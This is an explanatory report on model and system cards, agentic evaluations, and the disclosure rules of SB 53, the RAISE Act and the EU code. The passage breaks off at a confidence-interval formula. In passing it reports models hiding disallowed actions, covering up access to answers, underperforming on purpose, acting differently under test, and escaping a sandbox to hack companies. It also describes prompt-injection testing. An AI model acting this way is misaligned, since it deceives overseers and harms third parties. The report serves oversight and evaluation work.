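# Model cards and system cards: what they must disclose about agentic evaluations and how they are revised after release

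## What model cards, system cards and agentic evaluations are

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a trained AI model to state what the model is for, how it performed in tests and what its limitations are. A system card is a longer report that covers the model along with its safeguards, tools and release conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which build some of the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier models"), publish such documents with most of their major releases. Much of the testing these documents describe is agentic, meaning that the model works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, and testers score its actions rather than a single answer.

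### The original model card

Model cards began as an academic proposal in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which asked developers to publish a record of one to two pages with every released model. The researchers were worried that models performed unevenly across groups. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later documented how much more often computer vision systems erred on historically marginalised groups. Errors like these came to light only after the software was in use, and the documentation, where any existed, gave buyers little warning.

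The proposed card has nine sections. "Model details" gives the developer, date, version and licence. "Intended use" covers the purposes and users the developer had in mind and the uses the developer rules out. "Factors" lists whatever might make performance vary, such as skin type, camera hardware or lighting. "Metrics", "evaluation data" and "training data" describe how the developer measured performance and what data it used to test and train the model. "Quantitative analyses" breaks the results down by each factor alone and by combinations of factors, such as age and gender. "Ethical considerations" and "caveats and recommendations" are the last two sections.

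Model cards were meant mainly to show how a model performs for different groups. As an example, Mitchell and colleagues tested a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. Its false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" labels that were wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. Their other example was a tool that rates how toxic a comment is. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did better, so they urged developers to update the card with each new release.

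### From models to systems

Both examples were classifiers that took an image or a comment and returned a score, so a table of error rates described them fairly well. A large language model behind a chat service or a coding assistant is harder to describe because its behaviour depends on the software around it. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. They credit Meta with formalising the system card, under the name "System-Level Transparency", on the argument that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to agents in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, arguing that safety emerges from the interaction of models, orchestrators (the software that directs the steps), tools and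 data. A model with an administrator's password poses different risks from the same model with permission to read one folder, and testing the model alone would not reveal the difference.

A system card therefore covers things that training did not put into the model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for instance, describes a fixed text that the company places before requests from outside software to restate its safety policy to the model, and filters that screen incoming requests for abuse. Release conditions also belong in a system card. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, Google began the rollout of its Gemini 4 Argon model with governments and trusted partners and planned to reach paying customers and the general public later.

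Companies don't use these labels consistently, so what a document covers matters more than its title. xAI put system-level information in a "model card", Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", and Sidhpurwala and colleagues found no standard structure across companies.

Model and system cards have become much longer. In April 2026 Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to put on general sale. The card is 244 pages long, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Its topics include weapons-related and cyber tests, an assessment of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, the model's possible welfare, and the impressions of staff who had used it.

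Google divides its disclosures between a short model card and a longer, more detailed safety report. Google DeepMind describes its cards as "simple, structured overviews" on its index page, *Model cards*. The card for Gemini 4 Argon has 14 pages on training data, benchmark scores, intended uses and known limits, while the separate *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217 pages on safeguards, dangerous capabilities and the risk of losing control of the model. About eighteen months earlier, Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long, which an expert quoted by Fortune called "meager". On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the division into a short and a long document but complained that the long one often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant.

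### One run of an agentic evaluation

Much of that difficulty comes from the number of choices behind an agentic score. For example, testers who want to know whether a model can break into a computer might set up a practice server with a security flaw and put a secret string in a file that the model can reach only through the flaw. The model has to find the flaw, exploit it and submit the string, which lets the testers check whether it succeeded.

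The testers then pick a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during or after training. It may differ from the version customers get. xAI tested Grok 4 Fast on what it calls a near-final checkpoint. For its automated tests on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic used several checkpoints of Mythos Preview and a "helpful-only" version that lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. If the ordinary version refused a task, testers could mistake the refusal for a lack of skill.

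A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold, also called a harness, lets it act by giving it a task and instructions, finding any commands in its output, running them and returning the results as its next input. The scaffold also determines which tools the model has and how much of its earlier work it can consult. All this happens in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions away from real machines. Isolation can fail. Engadget cites a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026 that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies.

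The model requests a list of the services running on the server, and the scaffold returns it. The model then probes one of them, reads the error message and tries something else. This loop continues until the model submits an answer, stops without one or reaches its budget, which is a cap on steps, time, money or the amount of text it may process. A model that fails with fifty steps might succeed with five hundred, so the result depends partly on the budget.

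The scaffold saves every command, output and any visible reasoning in a transcript. A scorer then grades the run. In this example, a short program can compare the model's answer with the secret string. For a research plan or software design, the scorer may be a human expert or another model. Because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, testers usually repeat the run and report a success rate.

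However, a correct string does not prove a break-in. The model may have found the answer in a file that the testers left accessible, and someone has to read the transcript to check. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card includes a case study of a model covering up its access to the correct answer.

A score also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. For its automated weapons-related tests, Anthropic supplied tools and scaffolds, studied failed attempts, rewrote its prompts to address them, and reported the highest score that any of the tested versions reached. Without such work, a model may score low only because it was prompted poorly.

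### Ability, inclination and resistance to attack

The break-in test measures capability, or what the model can do when someone directs it to a goal. Other agentic tests measure propensity, or what a model tends to do without being asked. Testers might give the model an ordinary, harmless programming job with an obstacle in the way, then look for deleted files, unauthorized use of passwords or false reports of success. Anthropic writes that it has seen rare instances of its models taking clearly disallowed actions and, even more rarely, seeming to hide them deliberately.

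Attackers can also target an agent through the material it works on. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a code file, hoping the model will obey them as if they came from its user. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might find a message telling it to forward every invoice to a stranger. To measure this risk, testers plant such instructions themselves and count how often the model complies. Anthropic ran these tests on Mythos Preview separately for coding, computer use and web browsing, since each gives an attacker different opportunities.

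Developers group their tests differently. xAI uses the categories "abuse potential", "concerning propensities" and "dual-use capabilities", meaning skills with both harmful and legitimate uses. Under any scheme, the set-up depends on the purpose of the test. Testers want the helpful-only version and the best scaffold they can build when they are measuring the upper limit of a dangerous skill, but the released version with its protections on when they are studying how a product will behave. Anthropic states that results in the Mythos Preview card come from the final checkpoint with safeguards in place unless otherwise noted, and the weapons-related tests are among the exceptions. A capability score from one configuration and a safety score from the other do not together describe any available product.

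Propensity tests have their own weakness, evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Mowshowitz reads Google's report as evidence that this awareness is much higher in Argon, and finds mixed indications of how much it affected the results.

### Thresholds, safeguards and safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for using tests of a model's dangerous capabilities to decide what precautions to take. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further protection, watching for models that reach them, and having protective measures ready.

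A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer adds safeguards to a model. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, using classifiers (smaller programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones) and limiting who gets access.

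No test directly shows whether a model has crossed a threshold, so companies judge from many pieces of evidence. On the weapons threshold just described, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes, and it applied real-time classifiers and access controls to Mythos Preview anyway. Google, as quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Argon without its protections is approaching several thresholds, including one for help with cyberattacks. These judgements get harder as models improve. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview reaches the top of many of its objectively scored tests, so the company relies on trends and the opinions of its own staff.

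A developer may also take precautions that its framework does not require. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to partners working on cyber defence because of the model's hacking skill, but says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The company also publishes risk reports, which assess the danger from all its models together. A system card covers one new model and how that model changes the assessment.

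### An account written by the developer

The developer, which also sells the model, chooses the tests, runs most of them, decides which checkpoint and scaffold to use, and writes up the results. Outsiders also take part. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, for tests on cyber risk, weapons, loss of control and manipulation, but it incorporated their findings into its own overall assessment.

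In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on benchmarks of every kind. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A reader with a single score therefore cannot tell whether another organisation would report a similar one.

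Developers write their own cards, so they can present results in ways that flatter their models. Mowshowitz accuses Google of switching between two older Gemini models as the point of comparison so that Argon always comes out ahead. Developers also disclose their own mistakes. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic admits to oversights, found late in testing, that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

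Many people depend on model cards and system cards, and few of them will ever see an evaluation transcript. Mitchell and colleagues had in mind engineers choosing a model, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and individuals seeking redress for harm. Investors and regulators now use the cards too. Google and others promised governments that they would publicly disclose capabilities and limits, as Fortune (2025) reported, and California law now requires a published report on each new frontier model. Stanford researchers grade companies' disclosures item by item, and Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google no point on the question of which products supply its training data.

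When model cards were still two pages long, Mitchell and colleagues warned that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards. They recommended using cards alongside other tools, including third-party audits and adversarial testing by technical and non-technical analysts.

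## What laws, codes and company policies require

Developers began publishing model cards voluntarily. California, New York and the European Union have since created disclosure requirements that overlap with what the cards contain, and developers make further commitments in their own safety frameworks. The rules differ in whom they bind, what developers must disclose and by when, when they must update it, and the consequences of false statements. California's report is public, while the far more detailed report under the EU's code of practice goes to a regulator.

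### Whom California's law binds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*. The act applies to "frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full statute, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original training run.

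A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must report on risk assessments, and only they face civil penalties for breaking the disclosure rules.

### The contents of the transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model. Smaller developers need to include only seven items, none of which concerns testing: the company's web address, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

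A large developer has to add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and whatever else it did to fulfil its safety framework for that model. The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for these summaries. The reporting clause doesn't require outside testing, so a company that used no outside evaluators could satisfy that item by saying so.

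The definition of "catastrophic risk" narrows the duty further. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

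Autonomous crime and loss of control both involve a model acting by itself, so agentic tests are a natural source of evidence about them. However, many agentic results in current cards have little to do with harm on this scale. Tests of prompt injection against an email assistant, or of whether a coding agent deletes files against its user's wishes, usually concern smaller losses. A developer could drop such tests from its next card without breaching SB 53's reporting duty.

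### Using a system card as the report

California allows developers to publish the required information in a larger document instead of a separate one, and the statute lists system cards and model cards as examples. A card can therefore contain both required and voluntary disclosures, and the law does not require the developer to mark which are which. A 244-page card like the one for Claude Mythos Preview can meet the requirement, as can a much shorter one.

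In its findings, the legislature describes a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers were not providing consistent and sufficient information. But the operative clauses only list the topics to cover, without specifying a format, a set of tests or a common measure. They encourage developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice but do not require it. Two developers could therefore comply in full and still publish summaries that can't be compared.

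The deadline depends on the definition of "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count, so outside testers can work with a model for weeks before any report is due. The definition is less clear for models that go to selected partners first, which is relevant to the dispute over early access to Mythos Preview.

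A developer also has to publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The statute doesn't define that phrase, so each developer decides what counts. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide. Smaller frontier developers must also report on modified versions but don't have to publish a framework, so they may never have to disclose their criteria.

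A developer can change what an agent does without retraining the model, for example by connecting the model to a customer's payment system or letting it work for ten hours instead of one. SB 53 requires a new report only if such a change produces a substantially modified version of the model, and whether it does would depend largely on the company's own criteria.

### Redactions and internal use

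Developers may redact the documents they publish under the law to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader should then be able to tell that a passage on, for example, a biological weapons test is missing. It is harder to notice information the developer never wrote down, such as how many attempts a model had at a task, because the developer has to explain only what it redacted.

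SB 53's transparency report doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, because internal use doesn't count as deployment. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries.

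A large developer's published framework must describe how the company assesses and manages the risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. However, the company can keep its findings about a particular model confidential.

### False statements and penalties in California

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their own frameworks. The ban applies beyond the transparency report, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. Because it covers only these subjects, an inflated score on an ordinary coding benchmark would normally fall outside it, although other laws on advertising or fraud might apply.

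An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company honestly reports that its model is poor at hacking, but its testers had used an unsuitable scaffold. The company could argue that it believed the result. Its case would be weaker if staff had warned before release that the scaffold was holding the model back, because relying on the score might then have been unreasonable. The exception protects developers who make honest, reasonable mistakes, which are common in a young field of measurement, but it means that proving a result wrong doesn't by itself prove a violation.

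The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to the bill lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

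Employees may be better placed than outsiders to notice a misleading statement. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or handling critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and it lets them sue. It does not protect other employees who might know how a test went, but California's general whistleblower law still applies to them.

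Critics doubt that disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the act against ten governance principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship, and found only partial or vague alignment. That score depends on the choice of principles, which come from a broader framework for governing AI over its whole life cycle. The legislature had a more modest aim. In its findings, it stated an intent to create more transparency and acknowledged that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. Even by that standard, the act leaves readers dependent on how much a company chooses to put in a summary.

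### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows the California text. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

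Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's and California's requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does match California's law on the lists of contents, the deadline, the permission to use a system card, the rules on redaction and the exception for good-faith statements. The wording on frameworks differs slightly. New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how it approaches them. New York does not add "in detail" to its requirement for summaries of test results.

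The New York and California laws differ more in enforcement. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential summaries on internal use. A developer that wants to submit them on a schedule other than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to specify the schedule. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts before they deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. From 2028, the office will publish a yearly report in which it can recommend changes to the law, such as more exact reporting rules.

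### The EU's voluntary code and the law behind it

The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. Following the code of practice is one way for providers to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts, and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way.

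*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have still confirmed the code as an adequate way for companies to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

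Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatory must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. EU confidentiality rules protect what the AI Office receives.

If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the reasons for going ahead and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the documentation of the tests. A model could therefore be on sale for about three weeks before the regulator sees how the developer measured its capabilities.

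### What the EU's Model Report contains

A signatory must justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable, including its safety margins. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Neither American statute has an equivalent. A company might write that its justification depends on the model being unable to complete a certain kind of cyberattack alone. The AI Office would then know in advance which new result should prompt a reassessment.

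The code (Samwald and colleagues) is much more specific about tests than the American laws are. It requires the report to contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and to describe how the company conducted those evaluations, including the tests and tasks, the scoring, and the elicitation. The company must also compare scores with human performance where that makes sense, and across model versions and test settings. It must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place against its risks when testers have drawn out its full capabilities. Readers of a public card often need this last comparison when the capability tests and the safety tests used different configurations.

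Companies must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agentic test, a sample can be a transcript, which the code calls a trajectory. Companies must also hand over any particular trajectory that matters to their view of a risk, and the AI Office can demand more. Five transcripts are too few to establish a success rate, but they let an official see whether the model was solving the task, refusing it, or failing because a tool had crashed. Random selection stops a company from sending only favorable runs, though the sample may still miss rare failures.

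An appendix to the code, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, sets standards for the tests. Testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. They must also test it as customers will use it, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools, and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. The appendix treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. It also calls for access to versions with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate, and requires enough computing power for long runs and repeats.

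Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one or the company searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. The Model Report must include or link to the evaluators' available reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. If no independent evaluators were involved, the company must explain why. California requires companies to summarize the extent of outside involvement but not to explain why it was limited.

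The main weakness of these provisions is that several leave room for judgement. A company initially decides which evaluations are "relevant", and the code sets the standard for testing with words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "state-of-the-art". Small companies may also provide less detail. Readers of a system card, unlike the AI Office, cannot ask the company questions about any of this.

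### When the EU report must change

The strongest contrast with California lies in what happens after release. A signatory has to update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Samwald and colleagues give several examples:

- one of the conditions that the company listed in advance has come about;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed, perhaps after more training or with a larger budget for computation at the time of use;
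- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- the model or a similar one has been part of a serious incident or a near miss;
- better test methods or other developments suggest that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

Several of these triggers are especially relevant to agents. A new tool can trigger an update even if the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have not changed. So can a new scaffold that makes the old tests look too lenient or too harsh. Under SB 53, both cases depend on how the company defines a substantial modification.

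If the company changed the model on purpose, it must finish the update before customers get the new version. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, which the code doesn't define in days. Once its managers have approved the update, the company has five business days to share it. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why.

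A company must also send a new version at least every six months for any of its most capable models on the market. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. Because developers release models so often, the one-month exception could apply frequently.

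### What the European public gets to see

The duty to publish is much weaker than the duty to report. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the summary to describe the risk assessment results and safeguards at a high level. Signatories remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted earlier one.

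The case for this arrangement is that detailed records of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and that a company will probably be more open with a regulator than with its competitors. The disadvantage is to outside researchers and customers. They may never see the European document that would answer many of their questions about an agentic score, and a company can meet the summary requirement without publishing the scaffold, the tasks or any transcripts.

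Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. One ground for a fine is supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The same clause covers failure to answer the Commission's requests for documents, so it applies most naturally to what a company tells the Commission. It would apply less directly to a misleading sentence in a public card, though such a sentence could come up in an investigation of whether the company had met its other duties.

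The Commission can fine a company for negligence, which is easier to prove than deliberate deceit, and there is no separate good-faith exception like California's. The Commission must hear the company before deciding, take account of commitments the company made under a code of practice, and keep the fine proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Promises in the companies' own frameworks

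Company safety frameworks started as voluntary policies, but SB 53 now requires large frontier developers in California to write one, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use, but the statute leaves the substance to the company. The company must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

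If the company then fails to follow its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, the same as for a false statement. Critics have already filed a complaint over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model. The penalty makes specific promises riskier than vague ones, because a breach is clearer when a company has promised to publish every transcript from a test than when it has promised "appropriate transparency". The company can also withdraw a promise at the yearly review, as long as it explains why.

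Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explains its deployment decisions across system cards and periodic risk reports, so it doesn't have to repeat a long argument with every release. Someone who reads only the system card may therefore miss part of the reasoning. Anthropic can also discuss new evidence about a released model in the next risk report without revising the model's system card.

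California's deadline limits how far a company can take this division. The required summaries must be published by the time of deployment, so a risk report released two months later would be too late. The card, or another document published on time, must still summarise the assessments of that model and their results.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, the capability results for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for deploying the model. It may redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety. The promise goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because it covers the reasons for deployment as well as the findings. The framework doesn't set a fixed list of test details that OpenAI must disclose, such as the scaffold or the number of attempts.

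Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mainly covers risk management, but its commitments on dangerous capability levels determine which tests Google must run, and therefore which assessments it must summarise under California's SB 53. Google publishes a short model card alongside a long safety report. SB 53 allows this because it does not prescribe a title or length, and either document could contain the summaries.

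### How far the rules reach

The table compares the rules as they apply to a developer with a new model.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What the developer must state | Deadline | Duty to update | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Seven basic facts; large developers add summaries of risk assessments, results, outside involvement and other steps under their frameworks | At or before deployment, in public | New report for a substantially modified model | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers, with a good-faith exception |
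| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Same contents as in California | At or before deployment, in public | New report for a substantially modified model | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation, with the same exception |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Companies that signed and provide models with systemic risk | Full Model Report for the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | When the case for accepting the risks is materially undermined, and every six months for top models, with exceptions | AI Act fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
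| Company safety frameworks | The company that wrote the framework | Whatever the company has promised | Set by the company | Set by the company; in California, yearly review of the framework itself | In California, up to $1 million for misstating compliance or failing to comply |

A hypothetical case shows how the rules would apply to an agentic result. A large developer reports in its system card that a model completed 10 of 50 hacking tasks. Two months after release, its staff find that a fault in the scaffold had kept the model from using one of its tools. They fix the fault and repeat the test with the same model, which completes 30 tasks.

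California law required the developer to summarize the assessment and its result, but not to describe the scaffold, the tools, the time limit or the number of attempts. Because the developer has not deployed a new or substantially modified model, the statute does not expressly require it to correct the card after the second test. The original figure was false, but the good-faith exception is written in the past tense and appears to concern the time when the company made the statement. Repeating the figure after discovering the fault would be much harder to defend. The statute doesn't address whether leaving the old card online counts as making the statement again, so a court might have to decide.

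Under SB 53, a developer that learns more about a critical safety incident after reporting it "may file an amended report" with the state, but does not have to. The law has no matching clause for transparency reports. New York's text is the same on both points.

Under the EU code, the developer would have had to explain the test to the AI Office, including the elicitation, and supply at least five samples. An official who read them might have noticed the missing tool. The second result would require an update if it materially undermined the developer's case for accepting the risk. That seems likely if the developer had relied on the model being a weak hacker, but less clear if it had assumed the model was a strong one and relied on access controls. Even if an update is required, the developer has to publish a summary of it only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and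 the summary need not be a revised card.

The code's reporting rules on tasks, scoring, elicitation and samples apply to all evaluations, and it has no special format for agentic tests. These rules come closest to prescribing how a developer describes an agentic test, but they apply only to reports to the AI Office. The European Commission also lists the provisions it considers relevant to a model's autonomy and use as an agent. The one on evaluation governs how testers run a test, requiring them to match likely misuse and expected conditions of use.

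Neither state law nor the EU code requires the public card to include such a description, or requires a company to correct the card in every case where a result proves wrong. A company could take on both duties by writing them into its safety framework, and California's attorney general could then enforce them.

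## What an agentic test result must state to be interpretable

A reader can't learn much from a typical agentic result such as "the model completed 10 of 50 hacking tasks", because the same model might have completed 5 tasks or 30 with different tools, a bigger budget or another scoring rule. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure*, recommends reading AI safety tests the way scientists read each other's papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. For an agentic test, a reader needs about a dozen facts just to know what the testers measured.

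Agents are harder to evaluate because they act over many turns and adapt to results as they go, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An early mistake can spoil many later steps. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several agents, introduces "a lot more sources of variance".

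### Checkpoint and safeguards

A checkpoint from the middle of training is often less capable than the released model, so its score can understate the released model's capability. A score can also overstate it if the tested checkpoint was more capable. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested an early version of the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version. Naming the checkpoint doesn't show how large such a gap is, but a developer can estimate it by running both versions on some of the same tasks.

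Safeguards can change a score just as much. Suppose the released version of a model refuses 20 of 50 hacking tasks and completes half of the other 30, for a score of 30%. A version without refusal training completes half of all 50 and scores 50%, which is closer to what an attacker could achieve after getting around the safeguards.

Removing refusals doesn't always raise a score, though. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite an OpenAI card in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that the extra training used to remove refusals may damage other skills, and recommend testing both versions.

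The card should state which model version produced each result, because testers often have several versions at once. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions. METR doesn't specify in its post which version produced the main figures.

### Scaffold, tools and internet access

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out by acting. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the text a model can consult while it works.

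Both scores are correct, but the 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with another company's model on the standard harness, while the 99.9% may be the better guide for a customer who will use OpenAI's context features. If a card printed only the higher figure next to a competitor's standard-harness score, readers would credit the model with an advantage that came partly from the software around it.

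A card should also list the tools the model could use and report how often they failed. If a command line crashes in 8 of 50 runs, the scorer records eight failures that don't reflect the model's ability. Testers can find these failures in the transcripts and repeat the affected runs, but readers need to know whether they did.

Internet access can raise a model's score legitimately, by letting it read a manual or download a program as a real attacker would. It can also let the model find a published solution to the task. Without a record of the sites the model visited, nobody can tell whether the score reflects skill or copying.

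Internet access also carries risks beyond the test. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after incidents in its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access and added live monitoring to web-search tests that require it. If a developer repeats an old test offline, a new model may score lower without being weaker, so a comparison between two cards must state what access the model had in each.

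### Token and time budgets

A model may fail a task only because it ran out of time or tokens (the small units of text it reads and writes). Suppose a model completes 15 of 50 tasks within an hour, and 12 of its unfinished runs were still making progress when time ran out. The score is 30%, but a longer limit could raise it to as much as 54%. If every failed run had instead ended early with a wrong answer, more time would probably have helped much less.

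A reader needs to know the limit on each run and how many runs reached it. Developers can misstate the limit, as when Anthropic corrected a token budget in its card for Claude Opus 4.8.

### The number of attempts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses a practice network called a range to see whether a model can carry out a complete attack. It recorded 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts and, in later testing, 6 in 10. With only ten attempts in each test, luck could account for much of the increase.

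A 95% confidence interval shows how much. Testers calculate it with a method that, over many repeated experiments, would capture the true success rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson method suits small samples. For an observed success rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

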